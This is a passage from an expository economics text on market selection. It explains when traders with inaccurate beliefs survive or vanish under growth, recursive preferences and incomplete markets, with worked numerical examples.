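If trader i has the smaller bracket, the right-hand side is positive. A share cannot exceed 1, so log a_j is never positive, and the left-hand side can stay positive only if a_i shrinks to zero. The survival index is now

log β − D(p, b) − γg.

(Blume and Easley's version has (1 − γ)g as its last term, which adds the same amount to every trader's index.) The index is the same as the old one when there is no growth. In a growing economy, a high γ counts against a trader just as impatience or an inaccurate belief does.

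Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, proved the corresponding theorem for an economy whose growth is itself uncertain. The total endowment grows at an average rate μ with volatility σ, and traders agree about σ but disagree about μ. If trader i believes the rate is μ_i, the error relative to the volatility is δ_i = (μ_i − μ)/σ. Cvitanić, Jouini and colleagues (2011), in *Financial Markets Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Agents*, use the same model and write the index as

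ρ_i + γ_i(μ − σ²/2) + ½δ_i².

Here the trader with the lowest index survives. The first term, ρ, is the trader's discount rate, equal to −log β. The second is risk aversion times the average growth of the logarithm of the endowment, and the third is the relative entropy per year due to the trader's error. Yan's index is therefore the previous one with its sign reversed.

### An accurate trader who falls behind

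Suppose the total endowment grows by 3 per cent every period, whichever way the coin lands, so g = 0.0296. Ann knows the chance of heads is 0.6 and has γ = 2. Bob believes it is 0.5 and has γ = 1. Both have a discount factor of 0.95.

| Part of the index | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| log β | −0.0513 | −0.0513 |
| −D(p, b) | 0 | −0.0201 |
| −γg | −0.0591 | −0.0296 |
| Survival index | −0.1104 | −0.1010 |

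Bob's index is higher, so his share tends to 1 and the price of heads relative to that of a certain payment tends to 0.50. Ann does not become poor, because her consumption eventually grows by about 2.5 per cent a period. But the economy grows by 3 per cent, so her share halves roughly every 150 periods.

Once Bob owns almost everything, the interest rate must be one at which he chooses to let his consumption grow by 3 per cent a period. At that rate, Ann would choose growth of only 1.5 per cent if she could not bet. Her marginal utility falls faster than Bob's as consumption rises, so she would rather consume more now than save for a time when she will be better off anyway. Her winnings from Bob add about 1 per cent a period, so her consumption still grows more slowly than his.

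Blume and Easley consider it misleading to interpret the coefficient γ as risk aversion here, because the same calculation applies in an economy with no uncertainty. γ matters because it also measures how strongly people dislike uneven consumption over time. Without the coin, Ann would fall behind faster, because she would not have her winnings. If the economy shrank every period, a high γ would become an advantage, because people who dislike uneven consumption save more for lean times. Under constant relative risk aversion, γ measures both risk aversion and dislike of uneven consumption. Borovička (2011), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, studies preferences that separate the two.

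A small difference in γ can outweigh a small error in beliefs. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year with a volatility of 3 per cent, a trader who expects 2.5 per cent growth outlasts an equally patient, accurate trader if the mistaken trader's γ is lower by more than 0.71. A trader who expects 2.1 per cent growth needs a γ only 0.03 lower. Yan concludes that even slight differences in preferences can let a trader with persistently wrong beliefs dominate the market.

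Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, adds traders who judge their consumption against a standard of living that rises with the economy. If γ is above 1, the trader who gives this standard the most weight survives, other things being equal. This fits the explanation based on waiting, since a rising standard makes later consumption more valuable to such a trader. Muraviev's traders also learn about growth from a public signal, whose informativeness some overrate and others underrate. A trader who wrongly dismisses the signal as pure noise can outlast a rival who overrates it badly enough.

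### Identical preferences

If all traders have the same discount factor and γ, growth lowers every index by the same amount, so the most accurate trader wins, as in a bounded economy. Yan's calibrations suggest, however, that this takes an extremely long time.

This result depends on traders choosing how much to save. In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2004, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2006), Kogan, Ross and colleagues study two traders with the same γ who trade a stock and a bond but consume only on a final date. If γ is above 1, a moderately optimistic trader ends up with almost everything as that date moves further away. For example, with true growth of 5 per cent, volatility of 15 per cent and γ = 2, anyone who believes growth is between 5 and 9.5 per cent drives out the accurate trader. Traders this cautious hold less stock than would make their wealth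 grow fastest, and some optimism leads them to hold more. When traders with the same constant γ can also choose how much to consume along the way, the accurate trader wins again.

The result also needs relative risk aversion that does not rise without limit as people get richer. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob share a utility function with constant *absolute* risk aversion, except at very low levels of consumption. They then dislike a gamble over 10 units equally whether they consume 100 or a million, so their relative risk aversion rises in proportion to consumption. The first-order condition now determines the difference between Ann's and Bob's consumption rather than the ratio. If absolute risk aversion is 1 and each starts with 50 units, Ann typically consumes 4 units more than Bob after 200 tosses. By then, 3 per cent growth has raised total consumption to about 37,000. Their shares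 both tend to one half, and the price of heads stays at about 0.55 forever.

*Market Selection*, a 2009 working paper by Kogan, Ross and colleagues whose final version appeared in 2017, gives general conditions for survival when traders differ only in their beliefs. The less accurate trader vanishes if relative risk aversion is bounded, or if the total endowment stays between two positive numbers. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether risk aversion grows faster than the disagreement accumulates. In Yan's economy, the inaccurate trader vanishes if relative risk aversion rises more slowly than the logarithm of consumption, and survives if it rises faster.

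Kogan and colleagues therefore call constant relative risk aversion a "knife-edge" case, because the inaccurate trader can survive under a very similar utility function in which risk aversion rises slowly with wealth. How much this matters depends on whether people's risk aversion does rise with wealth. Cvitanić and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel, which found that households keep the same fraction of their wealth in risky assets as they get richer, as constant relative risk aversion implies. But this finding can't establish how people would behave at levels of wealth that nobody has reached.

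### Moving prices with almost no wealth

Economists had assumed that once inaccurate traders lose their wealth, their beliefs stop affecting prices. Kogan and colleagues showed that this does not follow.

Their simplest example has two dates. People trade on the first, and on the second the only share of stock pays a dividend between 0 and 1. The chance of a dividend below x is x², so low dividends are rare. If everyone has logarithmic utility and correct beliefs, the stock costs half as much as a bond that pays 1 for certain. Suppose a noise trader then buys the right to 99.9 per cent of all consumption if the dividend is below 0.001, and to a tiny fixed amount otherwise. The chance of such a low dividend is one in a million, and the noise trader needs only 0.3 per cent of the market's wealth to pay for this. Yet the stock now costs only a quarter as much as the bond.

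The price halves because the purchases leave everyone else with a thousandth of an already tiny dividend, so one more unit of consumption would be worth a thousand times as much to them. The bond still pays 1 in that event, while the stock pays almost nothing, so the bond becomes much more valuable relative to the stock. If the noise trader has even less wealth and bets on even rarer events, the price still halves.

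Kogan and colleagues then ask whether a trader with mistaken beliefs would choose to make such bets. They return to the model in which people consume only on a final date, with logarithmic utility, a horizon of 400 years and a volatility of 15 per cent. The economy grows by 5 per cent a year, but a pessimist who starts with half the wealth believes it grows by 0.5 per cent. After 150 years, the pessimist typically has about 0.1 per cent of the wealth. The stock then costs roughly 1 per cent of what it would cost if only the accurate trader were present, measured in bonds that mature on the final date. The pessimist's influence on the price lasts until about year 200. It doesn't require extreme positions, because holding too little stock for a very long time amounts to a bet on the economy doing terribly.

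The setting exaggerates the effect, since nobody consumes for 400 years and the benchmark is a bond maturing at the end. Their 2009 paper lets people consume throughout and uses a stricter test of influence, under which the trader must still affect the prices of claims on consumption a fixed time ahead. With bounded relative risk aversion, that influence disappears when the trader vanishes. It can persist when relative risk aversion rises without limit, because even small fluctuations in the vanishing trader's consumption then noticeably change the other trader's marginal utility.

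### Bonds that mature in the distant future

A trader who vanishes can still affect the prices of claims on the distant future, even when traders consume throughout and have constant relative risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, for example, a bond's price is the average of the prices each trader would set alone, weighted by their current shares of consumption. Suppose the accurate trader would set a yield of 4 per cent a year. A pessimist with 5 per cent of consumption expects growth to be 3 percentage points lower, and would set a yield of 1 per cent. The pessimist accounts for 7 per cent of the price of a 10-year bond, 51 per cent for a 100-year bond and 96 per cent for a 200-year bond. If growth has a volatility of 15 per cent, the pessimist will typically consume only about 0.1 per cent of the total by the time the 200-year bond matures.

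The accurate trader sees little value in a payment 200 years away, because everybody will probably be much richer by then. The pessimist values it highly, and holds claims that pay off if the economy does badly, when a unit of consumption is worth most. Cvitanić and colleagues prove that the yield on the most distant bonds is the same as in a market containing only the trader with the strongest motive to save. When traders differ only in their beliefs, that trader is the most pessimistic one. In the long run, the most accurate trader sets short-term interest rates, and increasingly pessimistic traders set the rates for more distant periods.

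These results assume that each trader makes the same error forever. Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, lets the error change over time in a market with one accurate investor and one inaccurate one, who have the same preferences. If the inaccurate investor misjudges growth by σ²η_t at time t, with a positive η_t for optimism, two running totals matter:

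A_T = the sum of η_t² up to time T, and H_T = the sum of η_t up to time T.

In continuous time, both sums are integrals. The inaccurate investor vanishes exactly when A_T, the accumulated squared disagreement, grows without limit. Squaring removes the sign, so optimism and pessimism both reduce the investor's wealth. The inaccurate investor's weight in the price of a bond that matures at T, relative to the accurate investor's, changes in proportion to e^(−γσ²H_T). H_T keeps the signs, so a year of optimism can cancel a year of pessimism. The price of a distant bond depends on the total growth people expect before it matures, and an investor whose errors cancel expects the same total as the accurate investor.

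In one of Majumdar's examples, an investor with 5 per cent of consumption swings between optimism and pessimism in 20-year cycles, misjudging growth by up to 4.5 percentage points. With logarithmic utility and a volatility of 15 per cent, the investor's consumption relative to the accurate investor's typically falls to about 1 per cent of its starting value after 200 years. Yet the investor's weight in bond prices keeps moving between about 4.4 and 5.7 per cent as the maturity increases. The yields of very long-term bonds still converge to the accurate investor's yield, because a bounded effect on the price barely changes the annual rate when it is spread over centuries. The inaccurate investor can therefore still affect bond prices even when long-term yields are accurate.

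In another example, the investor is always pessimistic, but less so each year. A_T and the size of H_T both grow without limit, so the investor vanishes but still dominates the pricing of bonds of long enough maturity. In Majumdar's baseline case, the investor's weight rises from 5 per cent to 5.8 per cent for a 10-year bond and 6.7 per cent for a 30-year bond, and it lowers the 30-year yield by only 0.06 percentage points. The weight reaches one half only at a maturity of about 2,000 years.

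## Preferences that treat saving and risk separately

Ann fell behind in the growing economy because, under ordinary expected utility, she cannot be both cautious about bets and relaxed about waiting. This link between the two attitudes also makes traders' saving offset their caution or recklessness, so accuracy determines which of two traders with identical preferences survives. If the attitudes can vary independently, the offset is no longer exact, and an accurate trader can lose everything to an inaccurate one who is equally patient and risk-averse, even in a complete market.

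### Recursive preferences

Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published the usual way of separating the two attitudes in 1989, building on earlier work by David Kreps and Evan Porteus. *Recursive* (or Epstein–Zin) preferences define a person's utility today, U, in terms of their own utility next period. The calculation has two steps:

M = (E[U_next^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)),

U = ((1 − β) c^(1−1/ψ) + β M^(1−1/ψ))^(1/(1−1/ψ)).

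The first step turns the uncertain future into a single number M, the certain level of future utility that the person likes as much as the gamble they face. This step depends only on risk aversion, γ. The second step combines M with today's consumption c, and it depends on ψ, the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, which measures how willing someone is to shift consumption over time. If the interest rate rises by one percentage point, a person who faces no risk will plan for consumption to grow ψ percentage points faster. Ordinary expected utility with constant relative risk aversion is the special case where ψ = 1/γ.

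For someone with a γ of 10, a fair toss between consuming 50 and consuming 150 is worth the same as consuming 54 for certain. Under ordinary expected utility, consuming 50 this year and 150 next year must also be worth the same to them as consuming 54 in both years, if the two years count equally. With recursive preferences and a ψ of 2, the toss is still worth 54, but consuming 50 and then 150 is worth the same as consuming 93 in both years.

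People with recursive preferences can also care about when they learn things. If γ is greater than 1/ψ, they prefer to learn the outcome of a gamble sooner rather than later, even if they cannot act on the news. Under ordinary expected utility, they would be indifferent to the timing.

### What happens to a trader who is nearly extinct

Borovička studies two traders with the same recursive preferences who disagree about economic growth. Total consumption grows at a constant average rate with volatility σ. Each trader believes the average growth rate is ωσ above its true value, where ω is positive for an optimist, negative for a pessimist and zero for a trader whose belief is correct. Neither trader ever revises this belief. The market is complete because the traders can continuously trade a riskless bond and a stock that pays out total consumption.

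The method is to examine the case where one of the two traders has almost no wealth left. The other must then own nearly the whole stock market and consume nearly the whole endowment, so prices approach those of an economy with only that trader. At these prices, the poor trader recovers if their wealth grows faster than the rich trader's, but may never recover if it grows more slowly.

Write ω_L for the error of the large trader and d for the small trader's error minus the large trader's. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* breaks down the gap between the growth rates of their log wealth into three terms, which simplify slightly when written with ψ:

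- reward for holding more risk: (d/(γσ)) × (γσ² − ω_L σ)
- loss from volatile positions: −(d/γ) × (σ + d/(2γ))
- saving response: (ψ − 1) × (dσ + d²/(2γ))

The small trader puts 1 + d/(γσ) times their wealth into the stock, so an optimist borrows to buy more of it. The extra holding earns the stock's true expected return above the bond's. This excess return is γσ² if the large trader is correct, and lower if the large trader is an optimist, because an optimist bids up the stock's price.

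Borrowing to buy stock raises the volatility of the small trader's wealth from σ to σ + d/γ. This slows the growth of log wealth by half the increase in variance, the same effect that ruined Carl when he split his money 90/10. The loss is small if γ is high, because cautious traders bet little on their disagreements.

In the saving response, dσ + d²/(2γ) is the small trader's expected risk-adjusted return minus the large trader's, each calculated under that trader's own beliefs. When ψ is above 1, traders who expect a higher return save more. When it is below 1, they feel richer and spend more, and when it is exactly 1, all traders consume the same fraction of their wealth. The d² term is positive whichever trader is more optimistic, because the small trader can always bet against prices that look wrong to them, while the large trader has nobody large enough to bet against.

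Under ordinary expected utility (ψ = 1/γ), the three terms add up to (ω_L² − ω_S²)/(2γ), where ω_S is the small trader's error. The reward for risk cancels out, leaving the difference between the traders' relative entropies divided by γ, as in the earlier theorem.

### The four possible outcomes

To find out who survives, one does this calculation once for each trader, assuming that trader is nearly extinct. If both would recover, both survive, and their shares of consumption keep fluctuating. If only one would recover, that trader eventually takes everything. If neither would recover, whichever trader gets far enough ahead takes everything, and each has a positive probability of doing so.

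Adding the two traders' growth advantages when nearly extinct gives

(d²/γ) × (ψ − 1/γ).

If both would recover, this sum must be positive, so two traders with different beliefs can both survive only if γ is greater than 1/ψ, which means they prefer early news. This preference does not guarantee that both survive, because the sum can also be positive when one trader's advantage is large and the other's is negative. By similar reasoning, luck can decide the outcome only if γ is less than 1/ψ.

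Average growth and the discount rate don't appear in these formulas because they affect both traders' saving equally. Borovička still has to assume that the traders are impatient enough to keep their utilities finite.

### An optimist against a correct trader

Suppose volatility is 2 per cent a year, γ is 10 and ψ is 2. Nina knows the true growth rate. Olga overestimates it by 0.2 percentage points a year if her error ω is 0.1, and by 0.6 points if ω is 0.3. The table shows how much faster the nearly extinct trader's wealth grows than the other's, in percentage points a year.

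| Nearly extinct trader | Olga's error ω | Reward for holding more risk | Loss from volatile positions | Saving response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga | 0.1 | +0.200 | −0.025 | +0.250 | +0.425 |
| Nina | 0.1 | −0.100 | +0.015 | −0.150 | −0.235 |
| Olga | 0.3 | +0.600 | −0.105 | +1.050 | +1.545 |
| Nina | 0.3 | +0.300 | +0.015 | −0.150 | +0.165 |

In the case with the smaller error, Olga recovers whenever she is poor, but Nina does not recover when she is poor, so Olga ends up with nearly all the wealth. When Olga is rich, the stock still returns 0.2 percentage points more than the bond. Nina thinks this is too little for the risk and puts only half her wealth into the stock. She is right about growth, but she earns less than Olga. She also saves less, because she expects a lower return.

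With the larger error, both survive. When Olga is rich, she pays so much for the stock that it returns less than the bond. Nina sells the stock short, borrowing shares and selling them, and gains on Olga, who holds it. When Olga is poor, she saves far more than Nina because she expects to do so well. If the discount rate is 5 per cent a year and the economy grows by 2 per cent, Olga consumes 3.0 per cent of her wealth a year and Nina 4.1 per cent.

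With these preferences, if Olga overestimates growth by up to about 0.52 percentage points, she drives Nina out of the market. If she overestimates it by more than that, both survive, however large her error.

If both traders instead have ordinary expected utility with the same γ of 10, ψ equals 0.1. Olga's portfolio still grows faster than Nina's when Olga is poor, by 0.175 or 0.495 per cent a year. But her optimism now leads her to spend more, which slows the growth of her wealth by 0.225 or 0.945 per cent a year. Her wealth therefore shrinks relative to Nina's by 0.05 or 0.45 per cent a year, and she vanishes in both cases.

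QuantEcon gives an example in which all four outcomes occur as risk aversion changes. The optimist overestimates growth by 0.5 percentage points, ψ is about 1.5 and volatility is again 2 per cent. If γ is below about 0.39, either trader may win, because a trader who falls behind makes very risky bets and falls further behind. Between 0.39 and 1.47 the correct trader wins, and between 1.47 and about 10.7 both survive. Above that, the traders hardly bet on their disagreement, but the stock's risk premium is so high that the optimist wins by holding slightly more of it.

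Borovička shows that a mistaken trader and a correct one can coexist even when total consumption is perfectly predictable and they disagree only about a random event that doesn't affect it, on which they bet. A poor trader who is wrong about the event loses money on these bets but expects to make money, and so saves. Both traders survive if ψ is above 1 + 1/γ, or 1.1 when γ is 10, however large the error is.

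### Pessimists

Pessimists usually do worse than optimists because they hold less of the stock and so earn less of its higher return. Suppose Pete has the same preferences as Nina and Olga (γ = 10 and ψ = 2) and underestimates growth by 0.6 percentage points a year. When he is poor, his wealth shrinks relative to Nina's by about 0.7 per cent a year, so his share of total wealth falls towards zero.

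If Pete underestimates growth by 2 percentage points, he survives. He is so sure the stock is overpriced that he shorts stock worth four times his wealth. His portfolio grows 2.3 per cent a year more slowly than Nina's, but he expects large profits and saves an extra 3.0 per cent of his wealth a year. The threshold for survival is an error of about 1.7 points.

In the complete markets of earlier sections, a trader who becomes more accurate has a better chance of surviving. Borovička points out that with these preferences, a pessimist who learns may instead move from the range of errors in which he would have survived into the range in which he vanishes, unless he then learns fast enough. How such a market ends up is an open question.

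In rare cases, a mild pessimist can drive out a correct trader. In QuantEcon's example, γ is 0.5 and ψ is 1. Wealth grows fastest with a fraction γ of it, here half, in the stock. But a correct trader who owns nearly all the wealth has to keep nearly all of it in the stock, which is riskier. A pessimist who underestimates growth by 0.01 percentage points puts exactly half in the stock and eventually owns all the wealth.

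### Effective beliefs and effective discount factors

Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, reaches similar conclusions in discrete time by describing every trader as if they had logarithmic utility. A logarithmic trader's split of savings matches their belief. For any other trader, Dindo calls the split the *effective belief*. The *effective discount factor* is the value of the consumption that a trader buys for next period divided by what they consume today, which for a logarithmic trader is simply β. The survival index has the same form as before:

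log(effective discount factor) − D(p, effective belief).

A trader's effective belief and discount factor generally depend on prices, so the index changes as wealth shifts between traders. Dindo therefore compares the two traders' indices at the prices that would hold first if one trader had all the wealth and then if the other did, much as Borovička does.

In one example, total consumption doubles when a fair coin lands heads and stays the same when it lands tails. Both traders have γ = 2 and ψ = 1, so they save the same fraction of their wealth and only their effective beliefs matter. One trader knows the coin is fair, and the other believes heads has probability 0.8.

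When the correct trader is rich, a payment on heads costs only 0.20 of the price of a certain payment, because there will be plenty to consume after heads. She puts a third of her savings into heads, which is too little for the fastest growth. The optimist puts in half, because his optimism cancels out his caution. His effective belief is therefore more accurate, and his log wealth grows by 0.059 more per toss than hers on average. When the optimist is rich, the payment on heads costs 0.50. He then puts two thirds of his savings into heads while the correct trader puts in half, and her log wealth grows faster than his by the same amount. Neither trader can eliminate the other, and the price keeps moving between 0.20 and 0.50.

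If the optimist instead gives heads a probability of 0.7, he has the more accurate effective belief at both sets of prices, so the correct trader's share of wealth shrinks towards zero. When she is rich, he puts 43 per cent of his savings into heads and she puts in 33 per cent of hers. When he is rich, the figures are 54 and 43 per cent. Dindo also gives a case in which γ is 0.3 and the mistaken trader believes 0.4. There, whichever trader is poor bets far too aggressively, so early luck can decide the winner.

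The example also shows why the correct trader wins under ordinary expected utility. If γ is still 2 but ψ is 1/2, the optimist who believes 0.8 still gains 0.059 a toss from his better split at the correct trader's prices. But he expects such good returns that he spends more, which makes his effective discount factor about 16 per cent lower than hers. He loses 0.170 a toss from this, so he falls behind by 0.112, half the relative entropy of his belief. He falls behind by the same amount at any price, because prices that improve his split also make him spend more. Dindo notes that changing one trader's preferences slightly, so that ψ is no longer 1/γ, is enough for the hypothesis to fail in some markets.

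### How plausible the parameters are

Borovička (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2020) argues that coexistence occurs for broad ranges of plausible parameters. He appeals to models of asset prices, which often assume γ well above 1 and ψ above 1 because these values help explain stock and bond returns. These values also imply a very strong preference for early news, which some economists see as a flaw.

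In *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, Havranek (2015) collected 2,735 estimates of ψ from 169 studies of how people actually consume and invest. He found that researchers too often discard negative or insignificant results, which raises the average estimate by about 0.5. After correcting for this, he puts ψ at around 0.3 to 0.4 for people who own assets, and considers values above 0.8 inconsistent with most of the evidence. In *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022) used 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from studies that separate it from ψ. After correction for the same bias, the average γ is 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

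With γ at 7 and ψ at 0.4, the top of both ranges, an inaccurate trader can still win under the formulas, but only if the error is small. If volatility is 2 per cent, an optimist who overestimates growth by less than about 0.11 percentage points a year takes everything from a correct trader. Between 0.11 and 0.19 points both survive, and above 0.19 the optimist vanishes. If γ is 2 and ψ is still 0.4, γ is below 1/ψ and every optimist vanishes. So Olga, who survived with either error when ψ was 2, would vanish with either error at these estimated values.

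These thresholds rise with the square of volatility, so doubling volatility to 4 per cent would make them four times as high. Coexistence is also possible with ψ below 1. QuantEcon finds it with a γ of 5 and a ψ of two thirds, when the optimist's error is 0.2 percentage points. But a trader can be wildly wrong and still survive only if ψ is above 1, the condition that direct evidence supports least.

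Recursive utility depends on its own future value, and an infinite horizon has no last period from which to calculate backwards. *Equilibrium prices under hidden Markov fundamentals* (2026) notes that, in continuous time over an infinite horizon, combining a γ above 1 with a ψ above 1 raises the separate question of whether the utility is well founded.

Even where the model applies, wealth moves slowly. In the example with the smaller error, once Nina holds almost none of the wealth, her wealth relative to Olga's takes about 300 years to halve. In one of Borovička's simulations, with a γ of 8, the traders' shares of consumption take about 2,500 years to settle into their long-run pattern. Borovička argues that the model has only one thing to bet on, and that wealth would move much faster between traders who disagreed about many things.

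## Incomplete markets: how missing bets let inaccurate traders survive

Accurate traders win in complete markets because they can bet against every error other traders make. Real markets have no contracts on most events, and they limit how much people can borrow and what they can buy. Inaccurate traders can then keep their wealth because their errors lead them to save more, because they cannot bet their future income, or because more accurate traders have no access to the relevant market.

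### Saving too much

Blume and Easley construct a market with one asset, which turns each unit of savings into 2 units in the next period. An accurate trader knows this, but an optimist is certain that the asset will return 3, and stays certain however often it returns 2. Both have relative risk aversion γ of ½ and a discount factor of about 0.35, and they start with equal wealth. A third trader sells them the asset.

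A trader with constant γ who expects a certain return of R per unit saves this fraction of their wealth:

β^(1/γ) × R^((1−γ)/γ).

Here the formula simplifies to R/8, so the accurate trader saves 1/4 and the optimist saves 3/8. Both earn a return of 2, because there is nothing else to buy. The ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 every period, and at date t the accurate trader has 1/(1 + 1.5^(t−1)) of their combined wealth.

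| Date | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate trader's share of the two traders' wealth | 50% | 40% | 30.8% | 16.5% | 2.5% | 0.05% |

In this example, the optimist gains only relative to the accurate trader. Both are so impatient that their wealth shrinks, the accurate trader's by half each period and the optimist's by a quarter. The optimist keeps postponing consumption for a return that never comes, so this relative success is not a sign of good judgement.

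Whether optimists or pessimists save too much depends on γ. The next table gives the share of wealth that a trader with a discount factor of 0.95 saves when the true return is 5 per cent.

| γ | Expects 2% | Expects 5% (correct) | Expects 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.1% | 94.8% | 97.5% |
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 95.1% | 93.8% |

This is the saving response from the previous section, with ψ equal to 1/γ. Optimists over-save if γ is below 1, and pessimists over-save if γ is above 1. With logarithmic utility, errors about returns do not affect saving.

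Optimists can also lead accurate traders to save less. Blume and Easley point out that optimists may bid up an asset's price until its return is so poor that accurate traders prefer to consume now. This is sensible, but it leaves them with less wealth.

### What the missing bet would do

In the example, the accurate trader has no way to profit from knowing that the return will be 2. If traders could buy Arrow securities on the two possible returns, the optimist would spend all their savings on the one that pays if the return is 3, and would lose everything in a single period.

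With beliefs this extreme, the new market would have no equilibrium, because the accurate trader considers a return of 3 impossible and would sell unlimited amounts of that security at any positive price. Blume and Easley's 2006 paper therefore includes a more complicated version in which each trader assigns some probability to the return the other expects. In that version, completing the market eliminates the optimist.

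Suppose the return is 3 in one period out of a hundred and 2 in the rest. The accurate trader knows this, while the optimist swaps the two probabilities. If they can buy only the asset, the optimist saves 37.4 per cent of wealth and the accurate trader 25.1 per cent, so the optimist's wealth grows by about 49 per cent relative to the accurate trader's every period. If they can also trade Arrow securities, the accurate trader's consumption relative to the optimist's is multiplied by 99², or 9,801, whenever the return is 2, and divided by 9,801 in the rare periods when it is 3. The optimist still saves too much in the complete market, but the effect is negligible compared with the losses from betting.

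### A market with only a bond

Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov (2014), in *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, study two types of people who disagree about how income evolves. One type knows the true process, and the other learns about it by Bayes' rule. In complete markets the learners lose wealth, as the theorem predicts, but when some of the Arrow securities are removed, wealth moves toward them instead. In an earlier version by Tsyrennikov, Sargent and Cogley (2012), people can trade only a risk-free bond and face borrowing limits.

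In an incomplete market, wealth can shift toward a trader with inaccurate beliefs. Suppose two people with logarithmic utility each earn 1 unit this year, and next year both will earn 1 again or, with a probability of 10 per cent, only 0.5. They value the two years equally and can trade only a bond. If the bond pays no interest, the person who knows the odds saves 4.4 per cent of this year's income, while a pessimist who puts the chance of a bad year at 30 per cent saves 11 per cent. If these two are the whole market, the interest rate adjusts until the pessimist lends to the accurate trader, so the pessimist gains wealth by being too cautious. In a complete market, the pessimist would buy insurance against the bad year from the accurate trader, pay more than it was worth, and lose money on average.

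This pessimist over-saves despite having logarithmic utility. Traders with logarithmic utility save a fixed fraction of their wealth when they can sell their future income, which then counts as part of that wealth, but in this market they cannot sell it.

### Income that traders cannot lose

When Bob's consumption fell toward zero in the complete market, he still received an income, but he owed almost all of it to Ann. Such debts are possible only if people can pledge their income for the rest of their lives and others can make them pay.

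Suppose Bob earns 1 unit a period and cannot borrow. Even if he loses all his savings, he has 1 unit to divide between consumption and new bets in the next period, so his consumption cannot tend to zero. He can also keep influencing the price by betting part of each period's income.

Borrowing limits protect impatient people as well. Beker and Chattopadhyay (2009), in *Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium*, discuss a 1987 model by Robert Becker and Ciprian Foias in which people own productive capital but cannot hold negative amounts. Under a condition on how the return to capital varies, only the most patient person eventually owns any capital. Everyone else lives on wages, and nobody's consumption tends to zero.

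Lenders often require collateral. In *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Rieger (2018) simulates a market with a bond and a dividend-paying asset that nobody can sell short. People borrow by selling bonds, and they must own enough of the asset to cover the repayment even if the asset's price falls to the lowest level it could reach in the next period. A margin requirement reduces the permitted loan further. If a share will be worth at least 80 and the margin is 25 per cent, its owner can promise to repay at most 60, and so keeps at least 20.

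Rieger restricts people to what the economist Mordecai Kurz called "rational beliefs". These can be wrong at any moment, but their long-run averages must match the data. For example, someone may alternate between giving a boom a probability of 0.7 and 0.3 when booms occur half the time. In the simulations, people with such beliefs survive alongside others who believe the long-run frequencies, and more disagreement can make the distribution of wealth less volatile. According to Rieger, Cao's 2013 simulations, which combined collateral constraints with ordinary expected utility, had found that less informed traders can even come to dominate the market.

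The traders in Rieger's model have recursive preferences, which can let inaccurate traders survive even in complete markets, so their survival may not be due to the collateral requirement. But market structure clearly matters. When nobody can borrow, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution ψ has no effect on the distribution of wealth, but when traders can borrow, those whose beliefs depart from the long-run frequencies lose more wealth if their ψ is low than if it is high.

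In these simulations, prices are most volatile when the margin requirement is in the middle of the range. A looser requirement allows more speculation, which makes prices more volatile, but it also makes forced sales of the asset less likely.

Losses can also be limited when every bet is available. In Tsyrennikov's *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Wealth Distribution and Asset Markets with Risk of Default*, people with different beliefs trade a full set of Arrow securities but may refuse to pay what they owe, so they can promise only as much as they will be willing to deliver. Someone is always at this limit, because people who disagree want to make very large bets. Wealth, consumption and asset prices are volatile in the model, and trading stays heavy.

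### When some traders cannot buy what others can

Many people own no shares, and some institutions are allowed to buy only highly rated bonds. Such restrictions can eliminate a trader who has made no error. *Long-run survival in limited stock market participation models with power utilities* (Kwon and Larsen, 2025) studies an economy where one trader can invest in the stock market and borrow or lend, while the other can only lend. Both know how the economy behaves, and both have the same γ, which is below 1. If they are equally patient, the lender's share of consumption tends to zero.

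The lender misses the extra return that shareholders earn for bearing risk. When the lender's share is close to zero, the lender's consumption grows more slowly than the economy by γσ²/2 a year, where σ is the volatility of total consumption. Patience can make up for this, because a discount rate that is lower by Δ speeds up the growth of the lender's consumption by Δ/γ. The lender therefore recovers if Δ is above γ²σ²/2. With γ = ½ and σ = 10 per cent, this threshold is only 0.125 percentage points a year. Kwon and Larsen prove that both traders survive if Δ is between this threshold and γσ²/2, or 0.25 points, subject to a further condition on the parameters. Their theorem does not cover larger differences in patience.

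The shareholder does not lose all their wealth in these cases. They must own the entire stock market even as they get poorer, so they bear more and more risk relative to their wealth. The reward for bearing that risk has no upper limit, and it rises until they recover.

Growth can also allow the lender to survive. Kwon and Larsen analyse a 2013 model by Prieto in which the lender has logarithmic utility and is as patient as the shareholder. If the shareholder has a γ of 2 and volatility is 10 per cent, both survive provided that the economy grows by more than 2.5 per cent a year on average. As in complete markets, a high γ makes survival harder in a growing economy, and here it offsets the shareholder's better investments.

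Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019), in *Market Selection with Differential Financial Constraints*, allow any number of traders, each of whom can bet on some distinctions between events but not others. Traders sign all their contracts on the first day, and total income is bounded. Everyone survives if all traders have correct beliefs and the same discount factor, and if, of any two traders, one can make every bet the other can. The more restricted traders are worse off, but they can buy claims on the distant future at the start, whereas Kwon and Larsen's lender can only keep making short-term loans.

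Traders with wrong beliefs can survive in this model if the better-informed traders face tighter restrictions. Suppose that each period brings a red or black card, and only Rita can bet on its colour. Her income is 1 unit higher after red, and nobody else's income depends on the colour. Since nobody can take the other side of her bet, she always consumes 1 unit more after red than she would have after black. She therefore consumes at least 1 unit after every red card, however impatient she is and however wrong about everything else. Guerdjikova and Quiggin prove that if each trader has a bet like this that nobody else can make, all of them survive. The result no longer holds if an accurate trader with no restrictions joins the market, because then only traders with correct beliefs and the same discount factor survive.

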